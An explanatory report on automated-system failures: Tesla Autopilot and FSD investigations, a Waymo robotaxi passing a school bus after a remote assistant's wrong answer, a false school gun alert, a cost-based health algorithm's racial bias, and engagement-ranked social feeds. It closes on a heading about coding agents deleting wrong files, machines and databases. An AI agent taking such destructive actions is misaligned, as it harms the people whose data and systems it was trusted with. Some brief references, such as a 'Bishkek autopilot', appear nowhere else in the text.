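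Tesla generally says that its systems cannot drive the car themselves and that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times, according to South China Morning Post's *US likely to single out Tesla for crashes involving Autopilot*. Much in Huang's case supports this position. He had received alerts on the same trip, and if his family's account is right, he knew that the car steered badly at this spot. Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Autopilot in Spotlight in New NTSB Reports on Crashes* (2020) reports that a game was open on his phone, but that the data could not show how engaged he was with it or whether he was holding the phone in both hands.

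Telling drivers to pay attention does not make them do so, and Tesla controlled the monitoring that should have detected when they didn't. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, said that if a system has known bugs, it is "pretty foreseeable that somebody's going to have a problem with it". NHTSA's later findings support him. Dozens of drivers did nothing about hazards that were visible for five seconds or more, which is too many to treat as exceptions and points to a weakness in the design. The Board's decision to name both the driver and the system seems right, because Huang could have prevented this crash but Tesla was in a better position to prevent future ones.

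### The 2023 recall

On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled every model with Autopilot, about two million cars in the United States. The company acknowledged that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse" and sent out a software update to strengthen them and make it clearer when Autopilot was on.

NHTSA closed its original investigation in April 2024, citing a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do (The Washington Times, 2024). It also opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes involving cars that had received the update. We can't tell from this number whether the update reduced the crash rate without knowing how far the updated cars had driven.

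*NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (PropertyCasualty360, 2024) reports that when the agency's investigators tested cars with the camera obscured, they could not find a difference in when the driver warnings began before and after the update. Part of the remedy was optional, and drivers could easily reverse it. One optional function slows the car more noticeably when Autopilot disengages, so that the driver realises it is time to take over (Fortune, 2024). The drivers who most need this function may be the least likely to look for it in a menu. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, questioned how a function that drivers had to turn on themselves could count as a remedy.

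### Cameras that cannot see the road

A second federal investigation concerns Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which can follow a whole route under a driver's supervision. In mid-2021 Tesla began phasing out radar in favour of cameras alone. It also introduced software to detect when glare, fog or dust had degraded the cameras' view. NHTSA is investigating whether this software detects the problem and warns drivers in time. A car that fails to detect another vehicle in fog is not necessarily pursuing the wrong target, but if it gives no warning, the error is silent, as it was in Huang's car.

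NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes. On 18 March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis, which typically comes before a possible recall, and expanded the review to about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) found that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either did not detect the poor visibility or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact.

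Tesla began developing an update to the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the agency. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. The true number of crashes may be higher, because limits in how Tesla labelled its internal data prevented a consistent search for similar cases.

NHTSA asked for much more detail in July 2026, with answers due by 12 August. Its letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), also questions whether Tesla's public statements match its instructions that drivers supervise the system. When a user asked whether he could text while using a version of FSD, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". In another post, he wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions". Musk wrote these posts years after Huang's death,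 so they have no bearing on what Huang knew, but they weaken Tesla's argument that it clearly tells today's drivers what they have to do.

In the letter, NHTSA also asks about a 2024 change to the "FSD Degraded" alert, which went from red to yellow and lost its chime. A less intrusive alert may annoy drivers less when the cameras can still see well enough, but it is easier to miss when they cannot. NHTSA has asked Tesla for any studies behind the change, and for how many times Tesla's detection software was right, missed a real problem or raised a false alarm.

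## A school bus and a school gun alarm: two failed handoffs to people

The driver in Mountain View had to notice for himself that his car was steering the wrong way. Other systems alert a person when a decision is needed. A driverless car can send a question to a remote worker, and a security camera can send a picture to a trained reviewer. That person doesn't have to watch for hours while nothing goes wrong, but the handoff can still fail. In Austin, Texas, in January 2026, a remote worker gave a driverless taxi a wrong answer and the taxi acted on it. In Baltimore County, Maryland, three months earlier, police pointed guns at a schoolboy even though reviewers had judged the picture correctly within about two minutes.

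### The question on East Oltorf Street

Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one of them passing a school bus at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January. The westbound bus had stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms, the signs that swing out from the side of a bus, extended. The weather was clear and the road was dry.

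An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. The rest happened in this order:

1. Three vehicles passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.
2. The Waymo sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. A fourth vehicle passed the bus, this time heading east.
4. The assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, replied "No".
5. The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same.

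Six vehicles passed the bus illegally, five of them with human drivers. Nobody crashed.

Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, writes that the passing vehicles prompted the Waymo's question, but the Board gives only the order of events. If Shepardson is right, the software treated other drivers' behaviour as evidence about the bus, which was a mistake because those drivers were breaking the law. The assistant may have been misled in the same way, since the fourth vehicle passed before they answered.

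The NTSB has reported that the assistant gave a wrong answer, but it has not explained why or determined a probable cause. The trade magazine School Bus Fleet therefore overstates the findings in its headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

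### Violations before and after the recall

Waymo's cars had been passing stopped school buses since the previous autumn. NHTSA opened a federal investigation in October 2025, after a media report of an incident in Atlanta (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*). By 24 November the Austin school district had documented 19 violations, and NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it would stop operating at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district wanted (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo refused. In one of the 19 cases, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a pupil was crossing the street (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

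Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its software includes features to keep its cars from holding up "priority vehicles", such as buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road. Getting out of a bus's way is usually helpful, but this bus had stopped so that children could cross, and the car should have stayed where it was.

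Waymo updated its cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the district counted five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had made software updates. Some of those cars may not yet have received the update. By late January the district's count had reached 23, according to Education Week (2026).

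The recall fixed the rule for how the car behaves near a school bus with its signals on. On 12 January the car stayed stopped until a person told it that there was no such bus. The rule gives no protection once the software accepts that answer.

Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that NTSB has since looked at another case, from 25 March. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. The agency says that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the inquiry is not a finding, and that Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a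 citation requires a record of the violation. Austin's buses have cameras that record violations automatically, but Koopman points out that reports in Atlanta depended on people who happened to be watching.

Waymo said after the update that its cars handled school buses better than human drivers do. Koopman roughly calculated that they were perhaps ten times worse. School Bus Fleet reports that Austin recorded thousands of violations in the school year, the vast majority involving human drivers, but humans also drive the vast majority of the cars. Settling the question would require counting how often human drivers and Waymo's cars each meet a stopped bus.

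### What a remote assistant sees and decides

According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the assistant can watch live video from the car's outside cameras, rewind it, and look at a 3D picture of what the software has detected. The software mostly sends questions, such as which lane a row of traffic cones is meant to close. In harder cases the assistant can propose a path.

The assistants answer questions from the cars but do not watch over them, so if the software makes a mistake without sending a question, no assistant is looking. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty at a time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Each waits in a pool, answers a question from one car and returns to the pool for a question from another.

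Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a letter that its assistants take "a matter of seconds" on average to answer a car's question, including the time they need to look. The letter was published in the same file as a self-driving truck company's response, Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026). Waymo measures its assistants on correctness and handling time. The cars may ask for help even when they could confidently proceed, and they resolve most questions before anyone replies. An assistant therefore can't tell from the question alone how unsure the software is, or whether the answer will affect what the car does.

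On East Oltorf Street, the car had been observing the bus during its approach, but it handed the job of identifying the bus to an assistant who knew nothing about the scene. The assistant's view may also have been worse. The three vehicles that passed the bus drove between it and the Waymo, so traffic in that lane could have briefly hidden the stop arms. A flashing light can also be dark when somebody glances at it. Rewinding the video would have helped with both problems, but it takes time. These are only possible explanations, because the Board has not published what was on the assistant's screen.

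A slow connection is a less likely explanation. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* asks whether a delay gave the assistant outdated information, and whether the assistant held a US driving licence. Waymo says the typical one-way delay for its American centres is 150 milliseconds. The bus stood still with its arms out the whole time, so a picture a fraction of a second old would have shown the same thing. The licence question matters more for the half of Waymo's assistants who work in the Philippines than for one in Michigan.

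The question was harder to answer because it combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so "No" could mean that the answer to either one was no. If the car had sent them separately, "no" would have been obviously wrong for the first, and the assistant would have had to look at the lights and stop arms before answering "no" to the second.

### When the answer contradicts the sensors

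Waymo says that its software can reject an assistant's advice. According to the newsletter Changing Lanes, the software is meant to compare the advice with what its sensors detect, and if the two conflict, it can ask again or stay where it is. All seven companies that Markey's office questioned gave such assurances, but the office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on them.

The safeguard may have a gap. Waymo says in its letter that the software is designed to refuse unsafe *paths*, and gives the example of a car that delayed a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. On East Oltorf Street, the lane ahead may well have been clear. The assistant's answer changed how the software classified the bus but did not send the car towards an obstacle, so a check for collisions would not have flagged it.

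How much should one "No" count? Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software puts the chance of an active school bus at 90%, which is odds of 9 to 1, and that assistants answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. By Bayes' rule,

odds after "No" = odds before × P("No" | active bus) / P("No" | no active bus) = 9 × 0.02 / 0.98 ≈ 0.18

That is a probability of about 16%. The assistant is usually right, so the answer should move the estimate a long way, and an active bus is now unlikely. But "unlikely" is not good enough for driving past. If passing an active bus is 100 times as bad as waiting for no reason, the car should go only when

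P(active bus) < 1 / (1 + 100) ≈ 1%

At 16%, the car should stay where it is. Even if the software had started at 50%, one "No" would only lower that to about 2%, which is still too high. A second "No" would lower the 16% to 0.4%, but only if that answer came from an independent check, such as a second assistant looking through a different camera or at a later stretch of video.

The car's actual estimate and the error rate of Waymo's remote assistants are unknown. Waymo declined to give Markey a list of incidents in which remote assistance played a part, calling the information confidential.

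Waiting would also have done little harm here, because a real school bus folds in its stop arms and drives away, which settles the question without any help. But a car that always waits can do harm too. After a mass shooting in Austin a few weeks later, a Waymo blocked an ambulance, and a police officer had to get in the car and drive it out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). A sensible rule would keep the car stopped while its sensor readings conflict with the assistant's answer, and bring in a second person if the conflict lasts.

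### The cancelled alarm at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice, eating Doritos. The school's cameras feed into Omnilert, a commercial gun-detection system that Baltimore County's schools introduced in 2023. When the system detects something that looks like a gun, it alerts trained safety staff, who either validate the alert and notify the police or cancel it. Principals and others also receive the alert, but only for information.

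Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the county police, gives the times.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert. |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | The district's head of school safety, a safety manager and a school-safety official who works with the police review it and cancel it. |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours. |
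| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". |

Allen told The Baltimore Banner that officers pointed guns at him and shouted at him to get on the ground. They handcuffed him, searched him and found the Doritos bag. "The first thing I was wondering was, was I about to die?" he said in an interview quoted by ABC 17 News.

The principal had not seen the cancellation. Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated why, and The Baltimore Banner reported the findings the following month. The alert came as a text message with a link to a video, which the principal opened and paused to enlarge the image. The cancellation came as another text, and the investigators concluded that a user could overlook it while zooming in on a phone. The principal also tried to contact safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after the police said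 they had cleared the school grounds.

Five people from the school system and ten from the police department received the alert, so some people in the police department could have known about the cancellation. One of the three reviewers also worked with the police. The officers who went to the school had been told about a person with a weapon. By then the report no longer made clear that it came from a computer's reading of a picture, or that three people had looked at the picture and rejected it.

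### Whether the system worked as designed

Omnilert and the school district both said the system had operated as designed. Omnilert also called the alert a "false positive", according to *AI alert system that mistook student's Doritos for a gun*. The two statements are compatible if "the system" means a detector that raises many doubtful alerts for people to check. The detector raised the alert, and the reviewers canceled it. The FAA defended the Bishkek autopilot similarly. But the review is meant to keep armed police away from people who have no gun, and the system failed to do that.

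Accounts also differ on what the detector reacted to. Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School* reports that an Omnilert spokesman blamed the lighting, the bag's colouring and the way Allen held it. The Inspector General concluded that the detector responded to the position and angle of the hand, not to the bag, and described an unidentified item that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers. When police showed Allen the picture, he did not think it looked like a gun. Outsiders cannot easily judge, because Omnilert declined to release the image, according to Particle.news' *Baltimore County Orders Retraining After AI Gun Alert Misreads Doritos*.

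Allen is Black, and his grandfather believes that race played a part in both the alert and the decision to call the police. The Inspector General found no bias in the alert, reasoning that the software does not take race into account. But a detector that ignores race can still raise more false alarms for one group than another, and only comparing its error rates across racial groups would show whether this one does.

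Particle.news' *False AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag Prompts Review of School Surveillance* reports that the police said officers had responded proportionally to the information they received. This is a fair point about the officers, who had been told that someone was armed, but it doesn't explain why the department sent them with that information.

The principal also had good reason to call for help after seeing what might be a gun and being unable to reach the safety office. But the alert was weak evidence, because fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts Omnilert had sent the district since 2023 required staff to notify the police. The Inspector General could not confirm that principals had received the training the district described, because nobody produced attendance records.

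The district retrained administrators in November and accepted the Inspector General's recommendations. These include training twice a year, reviewing how many people receive alerts, and using Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. On 7 November, police searched Parkville High, another school in the county, after another alert and found no threat. The principal said the police had ordered the search "out of an abundance of caution".

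### What a handoff has to carry

A handoff prevents an error only if the person gets the answer right and that answer determines what happens next. In Austin, the assistant gave the wrong answer and the car acted on it. At Kenwood, the reviewers got it right, but their answer never reached the person who was about to act. Better-trained reviewers would not have helped Allen, and a faster connection to the car would not have corrected the assistant's answer in Austin.

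The person needs to see the evidence, including whatever made the software unsure. An assistant who gets only a yes-or-no question may not know that the car has detected a stop arm. Showing the software's reading first is also risky, since radiotherapy staff approved mismatched scans that looked well aligned. It would be safer for the assistant to answer from the video before seeing the software's reading, then look again whenever the two conflict.

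How much a delay matters depends on how quickly harm can follow. The Waymo was stationary and could have given its assistant another half a minute with little harm. At Kenwood the reviewers needed about two minutes, and eleven more passed before the principal reported the alert. That was plenty of time to find out what the reviewers had decided, but the principal apparently had no quick way to do so.

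It is harder to decide how much authority the people reviewing these cases should have. Waymo calls its assistants' input advice, but Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a person who supplies even one necessary input can count as a driver. On East Oltorf Street, one word from an assistant was enough to set the car moving, whatever Waymo called it. An assistant's "yes, it's a school bus" can safely have that much power because the car only waits, but a "no" that contradicts the sensors should need more support. The Kenwood reviewers had the opposite problem. They could close the alert in Omnilert but could not stop a principal from calling the police. Giving them that power would be dangerous, because a principal who sees a gun should not need permission to report it. But cancelling the alert should have withdrawn the picture as a reason to call.

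When an alert is cancelled, everyone who might act on it needs to know. A separate text message is a poor way to tell them. If the link in the original alert had opened a page with "cancelled" written across the picture, the principal would have seen the decision while zooming in. The police needed to know too. Officers took six minutes to arrive after the principal's report, so they could have set out immediately while a dispatcher checked the alert's status.

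## Recommenders that ranked by cost or clicks instead of need

The reviewers in Baltimore County could check a picture for a gun, but nobody can tell by looking how much medical help a patient will need next year or how much a reader will value a post. Software that ranks patients or posts therefore uses a proxy, usually a quantity that a company already records, such as medical bills or clicks. It may predict that quantity very well and still rank the wrong patients or posts highest.

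### How a care programme chose its patients

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments with their regular doctor. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients who would benefit most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, using records from 2013 to 2015. An article in the AI Incident Database names Optum as the developer. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this type to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

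The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not race. It predicted the patient's total medical costs for the following year and used that prediction as the risk score. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent information to their primary care doctors and asked them to consider enrolment.

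The algorithm used predicted cost as a proxy for the need for care. This seemed reasonable because sicker patients cost more on average, insurers have cost data on everybody they cover, and one aim of the programme was to save money. The rest of the industry did the same. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

### Equal illness, unequal spending

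A patient's costs depend on how ill she is and on how much care she gets. Everyone in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues had insurance, yet Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The difference was $1,144 between patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which suggests that some of them got treatment late.

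The study could not determine why this happened, but earlier research suggests several explanations. Poorer patients may lack transport, or be unable to leave a job or children to see a doctor. Some Black patients distrust the health system, and some doctors treat Black patients differently. In one randomised trial, Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black.

Two invented patients, Anna and Beth, each have five chronic conditions. Anna sees specialists regularly and costs $2,400 per condition. Beth works shifts, lives far from the clinic and costs $1,400 per condition. The programme takes anyone with a predicted cost above $10,000.

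| | Anna | Beth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chronic conditions | 5 | 5 |
| Predicted cost | $11,800 | $7,100 |
| Actual cost | $12,000 | $7,000 |
| Error in the prediction | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Enrolled | Yes | No |

The prediction is slightly more accurate for Beth than for Anna, but Beth gets no extra help. At her rate of spending, her actual costs would pass $10,000 only with eight conditions, while Anna's pass it with five.

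Better data can make this worse. Suppose an earlier version of the software did not know how far Beth lives from the clinic and predicted $10,500 for her. Adding the distance would correct the prediction and remove her from the programme. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) examines how the choice of inputs affects which patients a score selects for this kind of care programme.

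### What the hospital's records showed

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients with their health in the year the score was meant to predict. At the 97th percentile, where patients automatically qualified, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, about 26% more than the White patients' average of 3.8.

A count of diagnosed conditions can miss illnesses in people who rarely see a doctor. That would make patients with poor access to care look healthier than they are, so the true gap may be larger. The researchers also checked laboratory results and blood pressure, and found that at the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

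To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In this simulation, the share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no algorithm would know in advance, so a second experiment gives a better idea of what a hospital could achieve. The researchers trained three new algorithms that differed only in their *label*, the quantity an algorithm learns to predict. The table describes the 3% of patients each algorithm ranked highest.

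| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, although that share remained well below 46.5%. The top group also accounted for more of the illness and less of the cost, so a health system that wanted only to find expensive patients would have had a reason to keep predicting cost.

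### Why the usual checks found nothing

A company that monitors a prediction algorithm normally compares its predictions with what happened. One standard test is for *calibration*, which means that people with the same score have the same average outcome, regardless of group. The care algorithm did well on this test. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

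Writing E for an average, the hospital's records showed roughly this:

E(cost | score, Black) ≈ E(cost | score, White)

E(illness | score, Black) > E(illness | score, White)

Monitoring predicted costs can show whether the algorithm predicts cost accurately, but not whether cost reflects need. More billing data would not have helped, just as repeated readings do not reveal a systematic error. The error was silent because the algorithm was judged on cost, and by that standard nothing was wrong. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the model would have passed a conventional validity check, since cost is a reliable and well-measured quantity.

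A simple comparison of scores by race would also have missed the bias. Black patients were at the 52nd percentile on average and White patients at the 50th, so the algorithm seemed, if anything, to favour Black patients. But Black patients were much sicker, averaging 1.9 active chronic illnesses against 1.2, so their scores should have been higher still.

Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions, but they did little to correct the list. The score had already determined which patients the hospital asked them to consider. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random from among those with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but a difference this small could easily be chance (they give a P value of 0.83). Choosing the patients with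 the worst predicted health at each level of the score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

### A new label, and what has changed since 2019

The researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 insured patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients.

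The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the algorithm's inputs and training method but replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. Since they changed nothing else, this is strong evidence that the label caused most of the bias. However, this was a test on stored data, and when the study came out in October 2019, they were still developing a better version that they hoped to include in a later release.

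The researchers also offered other organisations free help removing bias from health algorithms, according to NIHCM, a foundation that funded the work. Since then, the choice of label has become a standard item in advice on medical algorithms. For example, *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) includes a check on whether what a model predicts is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs or outcomes. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) presents a tool, AEquity, that compares possible labels before anyone builds the full model. AEquity identified the problem with cost from a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. It can only compare labels that have been collected, so a hospital that had only bills could not use it this way.

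### How a feed ranks posts

Social media companies face a similar choice of label on a much larger scale. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* reports that about 42 million daily users of Twitter, now X, write some 400 million posts a day, and each user reads only a few hundred. The software removes clearly illegal material, selects candidate posts for each user and ranks them. Companies want to keep people entertained so that they see more advertisements, but "entertained" is too vague to rank posts by. The software instead predicts engagement, such as likes, replies and time spent watching.

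In outline, the score of a post for a particular user is

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

Each P is the predicted chance that the user will take that action, and each w is a weight the company chooses. In April 2023, Twitter's formula covered ten types of engagement (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*). The weights can matter as much as the predictions. In code the company published that year, a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*).

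The example below assumes that a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 27, and it leaves out everything else. The chances are invented.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A friend's holiday photo | 10% | 0.5% | 0.10 + 0.135 = 0.235 |
| An insult to the reader's party | 2% | 2% | 0.02 + 0.54 = 0.56 |

The reader is five times as likely to like the photo as the insult, but the insult scores more than twice as high. The score gives an angry reply the same weight as a friendly one. Even if the software predicted all four probabilities perfectly, it would still rank the insult first.

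Whether this is a wrong-target error depends on whose target it is. A company that sells advertising may want engagement for its own sake, in which case the formula works as intended. The people using the feed presumably want posts they are glad to have seen, and engagement is a proxy for that.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues tested this proxy in February 2023 with 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

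Overall, participants rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher than those of a feed that showed the newest tweets first. For political tweets, they rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithmic feed made people spend more time on the platform, so anyone who monitored only time spent would have concluded that users preferred it.

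The political tweets the algorithm selected were also angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Across the feed, it selected more partisan tweets and more tweets hostile to the other side, and participants felt worse about their political opponents after reading them. This probably explains some of the low ratings.

The researchers also built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets they had rated highest. It contained less anger and partisanship than the algorithm's feed, mostly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them selected by the engagement algorithm, so a platform with millions of posts might get a better result. Participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than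 Twitter users in general.

### Experiments on working feeds

An audit like this records people's opinions of single tweets at one moment. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the experiment. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but had no significant effect on well-being. This shows that engagement can rise without any measurable benefit to the user, although life satisfaction is a blunt measure, because people could enjoy a feed more without becoming happier with their lives.

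Switching the algorithm on also moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. Switching it off had no comparable opposite effect. People who had used the algorithmic feed had started to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. Correcting a ranking therefore may not undo its earlier effects.

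*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and longer experiment, in which 9,386 people were given a browser extension that changed what they saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 US election and compared the platforms' own ranking with five alternatives. Some of these moved up posts that language models rated as compassionate or likely to appeal to both parties, and one added news from reliable sources.

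On average, the alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. Time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, while time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes and time on Reddit by 0.2. These small changes suggest that a platform can move away from pure engagement ranking without losing many users' attention. But participants reported slightly worse experiences, and their well-being did not improve. The experiment tested what researchers thought would be good for society, not what users said they wanted. A score for "bridging" content is also a proxy, and readers may not enjoy the posts that score highly.

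### Do clicks reveal what people really want?

Economists have traditionally given more weight to what people do than to what they say. On this view, someone who asks for serious journalism and then watches videos of street fights wants the videos, and gave the survey answer only to be polite. Survey respondents also misjudge themselves, get tired of answering questions about 20 tweets, and may give the answer they think the researcher wants.

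This is a serious objection to the audit. If people's stated preferences don't reflect their real ones, the low ratings for political tweets are not evidence of what users want. But then stated preferences should also be poor at predicting what people do when they act deliberately, which researchers can check.

In the autumn of 2024, Epstein and colleagues asked 715 X users about their values, such as caring for others, tradition and personal achievement. They then used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Users' stated values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they had chosen to follow, but −0.15 with the values that the algorithm promoted. A repeat of the study found −0.20 for Democrats but 0.04 for Republicans, so the mismatch is much more certain for Democrats.

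Different kinds of engagement also disagreed with one another.

| Action | Correlation with stated values, Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Likes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replies | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People mostly follow, like and repost what they say they value, so their answers reflect more than politeness. Replies are the exception, perhaps because people often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded actions, but if each had a weight of 27 and every other action had a weight of 1, they would supply about two-thirds of the total score. The claim that clicks reveal preferences does not explain why the action that least matches what people say they value should count the most.

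The figure for replies is based on only about 65 replies, 6.8% of the 961 likes, reposts and replies that the researchers recorded from 149 people. They also did not test experimentally whether replies cause the algorithm to promote content that conflicts with users' values. The results for following, likes and reposts are firmer, and they are enough to show that different kinds of behaviour give inconsistent evidence of what a person wants.

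*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports interviews with 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The participants blamed the feeds for putting engagement first. The researchers excluded people without such a gap, so the study cannot show how common it is.

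Defenders of clicks are right that surveys are proxies too, and the results depend on how people are asked. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48% of participants preferred a feed built from an interview about what they wanted, while 29% preferred the baseline feed. When other participants filled out a structured form about their preferences, only 33% preferred the resulting feed, while 28% preferred the baseline.

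### Finding a second measure

Researchers found both errors by comparing the ranking with a second measure of what it was meant to reflect. They used patients' illness for the care programme and users' own ratings for Twitter. Obermeyer and colleagues could use records the hospital already had, as the later radiotherapy audit did with stored scans, but Milli and colleagues had to ask users for their ratings.

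Blood tests and surveys are imperfect too, but they go wrong for different reasons than bills and replies do. A patient who cannot get to a clinic has low bills, but a blood test, if she has one, shows her blood sugar regardless of how little she has spent. People can reply reflexively, while a survey gives them time to think but also time to present themselves well. When two of these measures disagree, somebody needs to find out why before trusting either.

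Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven large social media platforms agreed that many platforms already predict users' survey answers and include them in the ranking. The experts also agreed that this can make users more likely to stay. But clicks are far more plentiful than survey answers and easier to predict, so engagement still dominates the ranking.

A second measure can also mislead if a company takes it too soon. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) collects examples from industry. When YouTube made its home page recommendations more varied, more people watched at least one video a day, and the effect grew over an experiment of more than four months. At the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of ads could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

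## Coding agents that deleted the wrong files, machines and databases

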